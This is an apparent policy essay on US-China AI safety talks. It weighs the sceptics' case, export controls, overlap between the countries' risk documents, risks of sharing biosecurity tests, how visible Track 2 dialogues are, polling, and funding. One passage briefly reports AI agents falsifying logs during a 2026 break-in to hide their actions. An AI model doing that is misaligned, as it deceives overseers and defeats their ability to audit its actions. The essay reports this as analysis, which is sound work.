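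McGuire thinks Beijing cares more about closing this gap than about terrorists using AI, and so will use any talks to ask for chips. His evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a similar account, citing four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the controls. But China's science ministry and internet regulator also took part, and the Asia Society thought the meeting as a whole lacked technical expertise. Geneva is good evidence of what China's foreign ministry wanted to discuss in 2024, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the government thought.

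McGuire also doubts that China would keep a promise to limit its AI. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare over AI. McGuire also thinks any agreement would be "impossible to verify". Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not what a data centre is training.

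He therefore wants "maximum pressure". He argues that if Beijing believed the United States was far ahead and extending its lead, it would want an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI. He expects Beijing would also comply, for fear that the United States would use its superior AI to detect cheating.

The problem with this plan is that it needs the United States to accept limits on its own AI when it is furthest ahead and has the least reason to. Strategists who think Moscow lost by making concessions to a stronger rival might also decide that China shouldn't negotiate from weakness. And a bigger lead would only postpone one danger that McGuire agrees the two countries share, since a Chinese model eighteen months behind the best American one could still help someone build a biological weapon. The delay would, however, give governments more time to prepare.

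McGuire is more convincing about how little the two governments can agree on for now. VOA reported that, after the September summit, he told a panel its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. Kyle Chan of Brookings is more hopeful about talks, but he too thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

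McGuire had also predicted that the two countries would give up the military advantages of AI only where nuclear weapons were concerned. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen in November would be evidence against that prediction if either government put it in writing.

His point about verification applies mainly to promises, such as one not to train a certain kind of model. It matters less if the two countries only exchange testing methods, because an American scientist can try a Chinese method and see whether it works.

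### The view from Beijing

Many Chinese officials and experts object that the United States wants to discuss AI safety while restricting the chips China needs to develop AI. A limit on the most powerful models would disadvantage China more if American companies had already built theirs. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Guest and Williams quote, says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". On this view, talks held while export controls are in place are unequal from the start, and Washington can use safety as a pretext for holding China back.

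Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from American behaviour that the safety talks and the chip controls were parts of one policy. A research centre at Fudan University noted that, around the time of the May summit, a US House committee advanced a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. While the presidents were meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the controls to cut the American lead to a few months. McGuire says openly that Washington should increase its lead to gain leverage in negotiations.

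But the objection applies to some proposals much more than others. A cap on computing power could preserve the current ranking, while an exchange about how to test models would not. People in Shanghai would also be at risk from a pathogen that a terrorist had designed with AI, regardless of whether chip rules are fair.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (2026), China also seemed to see the Geneva dialogue partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, much as it had once seen climate talks. This helps explain why Beijing wants a dialogue it considers unfair, and it gives American sceptics a reason to suspect that Beijing values the meetings more than the safety work.

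Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found that some experts thought a safety dialogue required keeping or tightening chip export controls, while others thought it required loosening them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supports talks on extreme risks but rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

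So far the controls have hindered talks but not prevented them. China announced the new AI dialogue in May despite the House bill, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The controls may still make Chinese experts less willing to speak frankly, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

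A narrow dialogue is more likely to work if the two countries worry about the same things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and papers from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba. The paper leaves out international declarations to focus on what people in each country were telling a domestic audience.

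The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages. They labelled each passage with the risk it described, the way of governing AI it proposed, or both. Two of them then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

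| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
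| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on subjects that matter least to national security, such as reliable AI, which few governments would object to. Dangerous capabilities, the subject of most current dialogues, got only a moderate rating.

Documents from both countries mentioned the danger that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but they approached it differently. CAICT, the Chinese state research institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already did. A model that refused to discuss banned chemicals might pass a Chinese test and still worry an American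 tester because it would help with a series of harmless-looking steps. A Chinese standards committee also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but much more in the American ones. They found little Chinese concern about AI's power to persuade people.

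The comparison is already dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents. Many of those passages were from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. China's AI safety framework now covers weapons misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the topics with the most common ground aren't necessarily the ones where talks would do the most good.

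One proposal is to divide the work. The two governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would deal with the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group that works on labelling AI-generated media could talk to Chinese companies. With the work divided this way, a dispute over chips in the official talks might not stop engineers from agreeing on a reliability standard.

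### What could go wrong in joint research

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field since 2017, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identified four risks of technical cooperation between rivals:

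- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help a rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as a country's power grid.
- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The United States managed these risks when it shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful.

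Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of research. The table condenses their assessment.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Extra help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI | Unlikely for most methods | Possible if a method reveals unknown features of a model | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
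| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable with the right topics | Little direct risk, but countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, though easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on the project | Misuse of computing power; tampering |
| Evaluating models | Unlikely | Possible, especially from methods that draw out a model's full ability | Depends on the subject | Small for shared question sets; larger for joint tests |

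They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they did not advise rivals to avoid the other two.

Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It can be safer than open-ended inspection because the two countries can agree in advance on what the inspectors may learn. For example, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

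Joint work on verification is also the best answer to McGuire's objection. If nobody can check an agreement now, the two countries could develop the methods first, without having to trust each other, and decide later whether they want an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying people to find flaws, so that neither country could easily hide one. But the methods are immature, and those that depend on special hardware might require each country to reveal how its chips work.

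Sharing protocols, meaning written procedures and definitions, would reveal little sensitive information because they mostly record what everyone already knows. A common definition of an "AI incident" would be a good candidate for cooperation, since the planned incident channel has no published one. Negotiating protocols could still become political, as companies and governments often push for standards that favour them.

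### Topics that leak least

In their IAPS brief on topics for Track 2 meetings, Guest and Williams worried that a participant might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI or reveal how capable a country's AI already is.

The second kind can easily happen by accident. If an American mentions that her company has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, a Chinese listener may conclude that the company's models are close to having it. He could draw the same conclusion if she described a sudden increase in security, or kept bringing up AI-designed bioweapons.

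Many useful subjects carry less risk. Participants could compare how their countries' regulations have worked, discuss when researchers should withhold a discovery, or work out what complying with a red line would involve. They could also review published research on how AI systems deceive people.

Some technical work is fairly safe too. Guest and Williams suggest research on how separate AI systems behave when they interact. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which interactions between fairly simple trading programs disrupted financial markets. One country can't fully prevent such failures if some of the programs belong to people in another.

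Other subjects are riskier to share. Details of how companies protect their models would help thieves, and methods for blocking harmful requests could help censors in China, where the government requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

Guest and Williams argued in 2024 that experts can more safely share tests for whether an AI system could evade human oversight than tests for whether it could help build a weapon, because a rival would find it hard to turn the ability to evade oversight into a weapon. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes this less convincing. The AI agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, an ability that a government's hackers would find useful. Experts can still discuss the results of oversight tests, but they should be more careful about sharing the methods than Guest and Williams suggest.

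All this advice comes from a fairly small circle. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both 2025 papers and contributed ideas to the IAPS brief. Singer co-wrote the Bucknall paper. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be.

### An example: tests for biological misuse

Suppose the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to compare how they test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover testing, among other subjects. Bucknall and colleagues' four risks suggest which parts of a test would be safe to share.

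In a thorough evaluation, biologists might write questions about how to make a pathogen, along with the correct answers. Engineers might prompt or retrain the model to get its best performance, because a terrorist may not give up after one refusal. The testers might also ask some people to attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and others to attempt it with only the internet. Someone then has to decide what result would be too dangerous.

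Comparing these tests would probably do little to advance AI in general, because the tests measure a model without improving it. However, developers sometimes work to raise their scores on a well-known test.

The risk of helping a rival is greater. Techniques for getting the best performance from a model in a test can also be useful outside it. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A technique that worked especially well for biology might give the other country a better biology model. The test questions could also help anyone trying to build a model for weapons work, because they would show whether it was improving.

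The questions and answers might also reveal secrets, such as which steps experts consider hardest, and a full set of answers might be close to a manual. By Guest and Williams's reasoning, an unusually advanced test might suggest that its owner has a model advanced enough to need it.

The opportunity for harm would depend on the form of the exchange. A partner can do little damage with a document about how to design a study, but joint testing could require access to the other country's models and the systems that run them, and the partner might tamper with either.

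The two institutions could therefore share how they design their studies without sharing dangerous material. They could discuss how to compare a model's help with what people can find online, how to check that a model hasn't already seen the questions, and what a developer should do after a bad result, but they would not exchange the questions, answers, prompts or biological data. Singer recommends almost the same division. He also wants AI companies to help the US government decide what to withhold, though he warns officials that the companies have their own interests.

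This limited exchange would still be useful because it would address the difference Siddiqui and colleagues found. The Americans could explain why they measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and the Chinese could explain why they treat such help as forbidden content.

But the Americans couldn't confirm a Chinese laboratory's claim that its model had passed. To do that, they might have to run their own questions on the Chinese model without revealing the questions to anyone in China. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. Until such environments are reliable, McGuire's objection about verification still applies to test results, though not to the exchange of methods.

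### How seriously China takes the risks

The exchange would be much less useful if Chinese institutions didn't use what they learned. Singer thinks China has changed since the Geneva meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Former vice-minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, and MIRI has collected similar statements by Chinese leaders. The laboratory's tests are stronger evidence than the speeches, because Chinese scientists did the work and outsiders could compare the results.

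McGuire thinks the Chinese government puts catching up first, which could be true even if Chinese scientists are sincere about safety. A state laboratory could study extreme risks carefully while ministers pressed companies to release new models faster. China's strict rules for chatbots don't show that it would accept limits proposed by a rival, because a government can regulate AI at home to keep political control.

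China's record on nuclear weapons partly supports both Singer and McGuire. Guest and Williams point out that China belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it competes with the United States in the same technology. But Washington says China has broken some of its commitments, for example through nuclear exports to Pakistan. China might likewise join an effort to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and then interpret the rules in its own favour.

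A Chinese sceptic could question how seriously Washington takes the risks. Biden's executive order supplied much of the American material in Siddiqui and colleagues' study, but it lasted only about nine months after they collected that material. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argued that Trump's 2026 executive order gave his administration something to bring to the talks, but the testing that order created is voluntary for companies.

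Better evidence would come from what each government did when safety meant giving up something it wanted. If a Chinese regulator delayed a popular model because it gave too much help with making pathogens, McGuire's view would be much harder to defend. Neither Singer nor Siddiqui and colleagues cite such a case.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. The Americans could use that conversation to ask what test result would stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, and who could block the release. They should expect the same questions in return, and would have to admit that their own testing centre can't stop a release.

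## How visible the existing work is

Outsiders can test part of the claim that this work gets too little publicity by counting the dialogues, checking what the organisers publish and seeing what pollsters have found. It is harder to tell how many legislators have noticed the work.

### Counting the dialogues

Concordia AI keeps a database of unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted eight since 2022, two mainly about frontier AI. According to Kimmel, the count had reached twelve by September 2026. He probably took the figure from the report's 2026 edition, which Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had announced in July. But he didn't list the twelve dialogues or say what period they cover, so some of the increase may come from a change of definition.

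At least a few of the additions are real. Concordia AI had earlier pointed out that Chinese and Western experts had no dialogue on AI and biology. Its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had started a forum on the subject in April 2024, and that INHR, another organisation that runs talks on AI, had added biology to its series.

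The total depends heavily on what counts as a dialogue about AI. In November 2025, thirteen Americans and twelve Chinese met in Los Angeles to discuss higher education, AI, pop culture and social media. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China People's Dialogue* says the series "has matured more into a traditional Track II". A count of all unofficial dialogues that cover AI would include this series, but a count of those mainly about AI would exclude it and might also exclude the digital economy dialogue.

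The count also depends on which countries are included, since a count of US-China dialogues would omit the talks between Tsinghua's CISS and European experts. Counting meetings instead of dialogues would change the total too, because IDAIS is one dialogue but has met five times. Sources also differ on the number of rounds. In 2026, China Focus reported twelve rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, while the organisers counted fourteen in their own book that year.

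Any count of this kind is probably too low, because it relies mostly on public information. The Financial Times revealed the 2023 Geneva meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts in January 2024. If Concordia AI had drawn up its list a month earlier, it would have had no press reports of them. There may be other meetings that nobody has reported. But a running total can overstate how active the field is if some of the dialogues have stopped meeting.

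Concordia AI also found that the United States and China had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects in 2024. The eight AI dialogues include some with other Western countries, so they can't be counted as a fifth of that total. The two on frontier AI were a very small part of unofficial diplomacy at the time.

### What an outsider can look up

The table shows how much information is available about nine efforts outside government, with the official dialogue at the bottom for comparison. A question mark means the answer is uncertain.

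| Effort | Own public page | Named participants | Published text | Named funders | Coverage by a large international news organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Digital economy dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Asia Society Track 1.5 dialogue | Yes | Some | Official account | ? | Chinese state media |
| Inter Mediate-Grandview dialogue | ? | ? | Supporter's summary | For one round | ? |
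| Geneva company meetings | ? | Organisations only | No | ? | Yes |
| IDAIS | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Official US-China dialogue | Yes | Lead officials | Separate accounts | Governments | Yes |

Most of these efforts have a public page and have published a text, but it is much harder to find out who pays for them.

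The Geneva meetings produced no publications but still attracted international coverage. A secret meeting between OpenAI and Chinese experts makes a better news story than the fourteenth round of a discussion about definitions. Organisers who want more coverage may therefore need to do more than publish another document.

Some of the organizations involved already try to reach the public. Brookings held a public online event about its dialogue in January 2025 for viewers in the United States and Asia. In May 2026 Tsinghua CISS devoted the second episode of its podcast, *SinoAI Insights*, to what Track 2 talks could contribute to the official dialogue. Brookings released its own podcast from Geneva that July. Anyone can listen, but think tank podcasts probably attract mostly people who already follow the subject.

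Kimmel's suggestion might reach further. He wants the US government to invite public comments on AI, as it did for its planned Board of Trade with China after the Beijing summit of May 2026. It would ask companies and researchers which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government taking part. If it published the replies, legislators could see which organisations supported talks and what they wanted from them.

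### Applying the four tests

None of these efforts clearly meets all four criteria for a visible coalition: named members in at least two rival powers, a shared public demand, persistence, and recognition by the press and legislators. The efforts backed by Chinese organisations are not well known, and no Chinese organisation is among the leaders of the best-known campaigns.

The digital economy dialogue comes closer to passing the tests than its name might suggest. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund have convened it eight times, and in the 2025 agreement the participants asked for talks on loss of control. The two organisations did not make that request themselves. To fully pass the second and third tests, they would have to adopt the request and keep repeating it. There is little sign that many legislators know about it.

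IDAIS also has organisations behind it, although its statements come from individual scientists. China Focus names the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as co-hosts of the 2025 meeting. If they and the Safe AI Forum signed one short demand, such as independent testing of the most advanced models, and kept making it, IDAIS would pass the first three tests. The fourth is harder to pass. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the scientists' statements from Ditchley and Beijing, which shows that at least one United Nations agency has noticed them, but not that members of Congress have.

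The Global Call for AI Red Lines could pass the first test if Concordia AI joined as an organisation. But Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, who signed as an individual, might reasonably worry about how the Chinese authorities would react to a public campaign.

"Pacing the Frontier" has gained the most recognition. The letter is only four months old, so it is early to say that it has lasted, but its bigger problem is that it has no Chinese member. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence has far more signatures, but it also lacks a Chinese member organisation, and more American signatures would not change that.

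Research partnerships come closest to passing the first test easily. According to China Focus, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI published a paper on international scientific assessments of AI risk in August 2024. In March 2025 they published another, with an Oxford institute, on AI safety as a global public good. The papers don't commit the partners to a campaign, but they show that an American and a Chinese organisation can put their names to the same text, which hasn't happened with the open letters.

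### Who has noticed

Even an official Chinese body can attract little attention abroad. CnAISDA, the network China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was four months old when the Carnegie Endowment published a study of it in June 2025. Carnegie wrote that "little has been publicly reported" on the network and called the study the first comprehensive analysis.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* gives a more recent example. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said no American news outlet had covered the opening of an AI safety institute at China's leading university, while a large Chinese technology company was using an AI agent to write a daily report on American discussions of AI safety. This is one visitor's account, and most university institutes open without newspaper coverage. But it fits the common complaint that Chinese experts read much more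 American work than Americans read Chinese work.

Chinese researchers now publish far more papers on AI safety than they did in 2023. The Cognitive Revolution reported that Concordia AI's database had gone from a couple of these papers a month that year to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, and called this a more than tenfold rise. The true increase is probably a little smaller, because Concordia AI's own review put the 2023 average at about seven a month. That would make it a seven- to ninefold rise, which is still fast enough that an American's opinion of Chinese safety research from 2023 would now be badly out of date.

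Members of Congress are the most important audience for the argument about a coalition, but the evidence about them is weak. China Focus says that the people who attend Track 2 talks on AI and the people who brief congressional committees on AI strategy work in largely separate circles. Foundations concerned with AI safety pay for much of the first group's work. The essay says the second group's think tanks rely on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. As an example of the gap, it says the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary has no route into the work of NIST, the US government's standards agency.

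This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure it, and there are exceptions, such as Mark Beall, who has testified before Congress and joined talks in China. Researchers could learn more by asking congressional staff who work on AI to name one unofficial US-China dialogue on the subject and one of its recommendations. If few could, the claim that the work is underpublicised would have much better support.

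It is also hard to judge from examples whether the press treats AI mainly as a race. The attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel fit the race story, but the Associated Press ran an article about the need for cooperation, and KPBS covered unofficial talks sympathetically. A fair test would be to have two people independently mark each article in a random sample about AI and China as describing a race, a shared danger or both. Siddiqui and colleagues used a similar method on government documents. The sample should include Chinese newspapers too, because a race story in one country can provoke one in the other.

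### What the polls ask

Pollsters have asked Americans about the AI race, AI regulation and relations with China. They seem to have asked much less often about cooperating with China on AI, so the public's view has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026 and asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was extremely or very important (54% to 34%). The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

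Most Americans want the United States to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Some of them may also want a way to warn Beijing about an accident, and the question doesn't separate them from people who would refuse any contact.

The same survey found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while a third weren't sure. Most specialists put the United States ahead. The argument that the United States can safely talk to China because it is winning therefore depends on a claim that few Americans believe.

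Pollsters have also asked people to choose between safety and speed. In a survey for Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some supporters may care about the privacy of their medical records and have no opinion about dangerous models.

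Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in its April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules for AI, even if America might lose its lead as a result. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a March poll. A coalition of creative organisations paid for that poll and had an interest in the result, because their members fear losing work to AI.

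These results are evidence against the belief of some politicians that voters will punish any restraint in the race with China. But they are about American rules for American companies, and a voter might support those rules and still think it naive to talk to Beijing about them.

Polls on China in general are mixed. A June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, found fairly broad support for more cooperation on diplomatic issues that affect both countries, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). A 2025 poll by the think tank Third Way found that a majority preferred to cooperate and look for "areas of agreement", up from 32% in 2023. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the result in *Majority of Americans now want to cooperate with China, poll finds* (2025). It had an obvious reason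 to publicise the poll, although the poll was American.

Other surveys found more suspicion. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (Montanaro, 2026) describes a poll for NPR and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* found that only 34% wanted broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57% in 2021, but it also reported agreement between the parties on restricting technology exports.

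American Compass, a conservative think tank interested in separating the US and Chinese economies, found much the same split. Even among respondents it classed as China hawks, 55% favoured closer economic cooperation and 24% favoured further separation. But most Americans it surveyed were sceptical of sharing technology with China.

These answers are consistent if people distinguish dealing with China from giving it technology. If so, an incident channel might be popular and a joint research laboratory might not, and a coalition would do better to lead with the channel. This is only a guess, but a pollster could test it by asking whether the two governments should warn each other about serious AI accidents while they continue to compete and restrict technology exports. Asking half of the sample the same question without the words about competition would show how much the wording matters.

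All these surveys were of Americans. Surveys in China would be useful too, but comparing them with the American ones would need care, because people in China may hesitate to disagree with their government when a stranger asks about policy. Xi has publicly endorsed the AI dialogue, so high support for it could partly be support for Xi.

### Money and the stakes

People sometimes say the work is neglected "relative to the stakes", meaning that governments and donors spend too little on it given how much harm advanced AI could do. Testing this claim requires knowing what the dialogues cost. Brookings named the two private funders of its dialogue but not how much they gave. China Focus also lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the donors supporting this kind of research and dialogue. Knowing who the funders are helps readers judge who might influence the work, but not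 whether it is underfunded.

The Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue with China gives a rough idea of the cost. It received about $5 million over 15 years, which works out like this:

- $5 million ÷ 15 years = about $333,000 a year for one dialogue.
- $333,000 × 12 dialogues = about $4 million a year, if each of the AI dialogues in Concordia AI's latest count cost the same.

The second figure is an illustration, not an estimate of actual spending. Some of the AI dialogues are probably cheaper than the nuclear one, and the $5 million isn't adjusted for inflation. Still, the sum is small by the standards of American politics. At that rate, the $100 million raised by the political fund Leading the Future would pay for twelve dialogues for 25 years.

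The ratio between the two figures doesn't prove neglect, because dialogues are inexpensive. Forty people can discuss definitions in a hotel for two days at a tiny fraction of the cost of an election campaign, and spending ten times as much wouldn't make the discussion ten times better. Nuclear risk reduction as a whole would be an even less equal comparison, since it can include dismantling missiles and guarding uranium. The size of the stakes doesn't prove neglect either, because a very large danger doesn't make an additional meeting useful.

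Money may not be the main limit on these talks, since a larger Pentagon grant couldn't have made Beijing send more people to the nuclear dialogue.

A better way to look for neglect is to ask what useful work nobody is doing and whether more money would get it done. In 2024 Concordia AI found that the dialogues had too few academic scientists, people from industry, and specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The forum on AI and biology helped to fill one of these gaps and may have been a response to it. A donor could ask the organisers of the dialogues what it would cost to bring ten more of these specialists to each round, and whether the Chinese ones would get permission to travel.

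## Whether quiet talks or public pressure move governments

Publicising these dialogues, or protecting them from publicity, is only worthwhile if they change what governments do. Two official results on AI can be checked: the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, and the incident channel announced in September 2026. Participants in unofficial talks have claimed some credit for the official work on AI. There is little evidence for those claims, so the Cold War, which historians have had decades to study, is a useful comparison.

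### Where the nuclear statement came from

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has the most obvious claim to credit for the nuclear statement, because its two teams had agreed on human control by April 2024, seven months before the presidents did.

The dialogue's first published results don't cover who should control a nuclear launch. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) described what the teams had agreed in their first three rounds, including principles on international law and human oversight of AI weapons.

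In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up, urged Washington to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, noted that Chinese participants in unofficial "Track 2" talks had been hesitant to say that their country would make this commitment.

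This is unusually good evidence because the commission was not promoting a dialogue and reported that the idea had met resistance. But it didn't say which dialogue it meant or who had proposed the idea. It also described human control as existing US policy, so the American participants may have got the idea from their own government.

The US government then pursued the idea in public, starting with its joint promise with Britain and France in 2022. Colin Kahl, who now leads the Brookings team, was the Pentagon's top policy official at the time, so he didn't need a Track 2 dialogue to learn about the idea. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. So Beijing had heard the proposal from American officials before Biden met Xi in November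 2023.

Some experts expected an easy agreement at that summit. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that anything the two sides agreed would be "low-hanging fruit". But according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the presidents didn't agree on the nuclear promise, and Sullivan was left to continue the discussion with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. Other countries had doubts about the promise too, and the United States, which had put it in a draft declaration on military AI that February, later removed it so that more governments would sign.

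In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match the American promise, according to RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore. China refused at the Geneva talks that month, according to their co-chair Tarun Chhabra (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Brookings had announced only weeks earlier that its Chinese partners agreed with the principle, but agreement among the experts hadn't settled the matter for their government.

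The Chinese experts may have helped change their government's position between May and November 2024. The order of events fits, since the experts were hesitant in 2021 but had agreed by April 2024, before the government did. But Tsinghua's team is close to the state, and its members may have felt free to agree because officials were already considering the idea. Beijing may also have delayed the concession so that Xi would have something to announce.

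Lawfare suggested that China was reluctant at first because people tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival, and because the United States was offering nothing new, having already made the promise. If so, Track 2 talks could have helped by letting a Chinese scholar recommend the idea to officials as his own, though no public account says that one did.

The official account credits diplomats. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to visibly differ with Russia to agree to it. He called Track 2 talks valuable but didn't credit them with the statement. Sullivan led the official effort, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

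A participant in the Thailand talks made the narrower claim to DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the 2023 summit without Track 2, which had made officials comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. This is more plausible than a claim to have supplied the wording. But the participant was anonymous and had an interest in crediting Track 2, and other people were also pressing for the leaders to discuss AI. Before the summit, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had publicly urged Biden and Xi to do so there in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023).

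The two governments may also have had less to settle than the long negotiation suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander argued in a July 2026 commentary for Brookings that each government already thought human control was sensible for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only when and how to say so. Sullivan said in 2024 that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons (Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)).

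The dialogues probably made the idea more familiar to Chinese experts. But the US government had the idea at least as early as they did, and no public evidence shows who, if anyone, carried it from the dialogues to Chinese officials.

### Where the incident channel came from

The idea of an agreement on AI incidents also predates the official talks. In 2021 NSCAI suggested that the United States, Russia and China negotiate one for autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to keep encounters between the two navies from escalating. In January 2024 a Brookings article recommended sharing information about AI incidents, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

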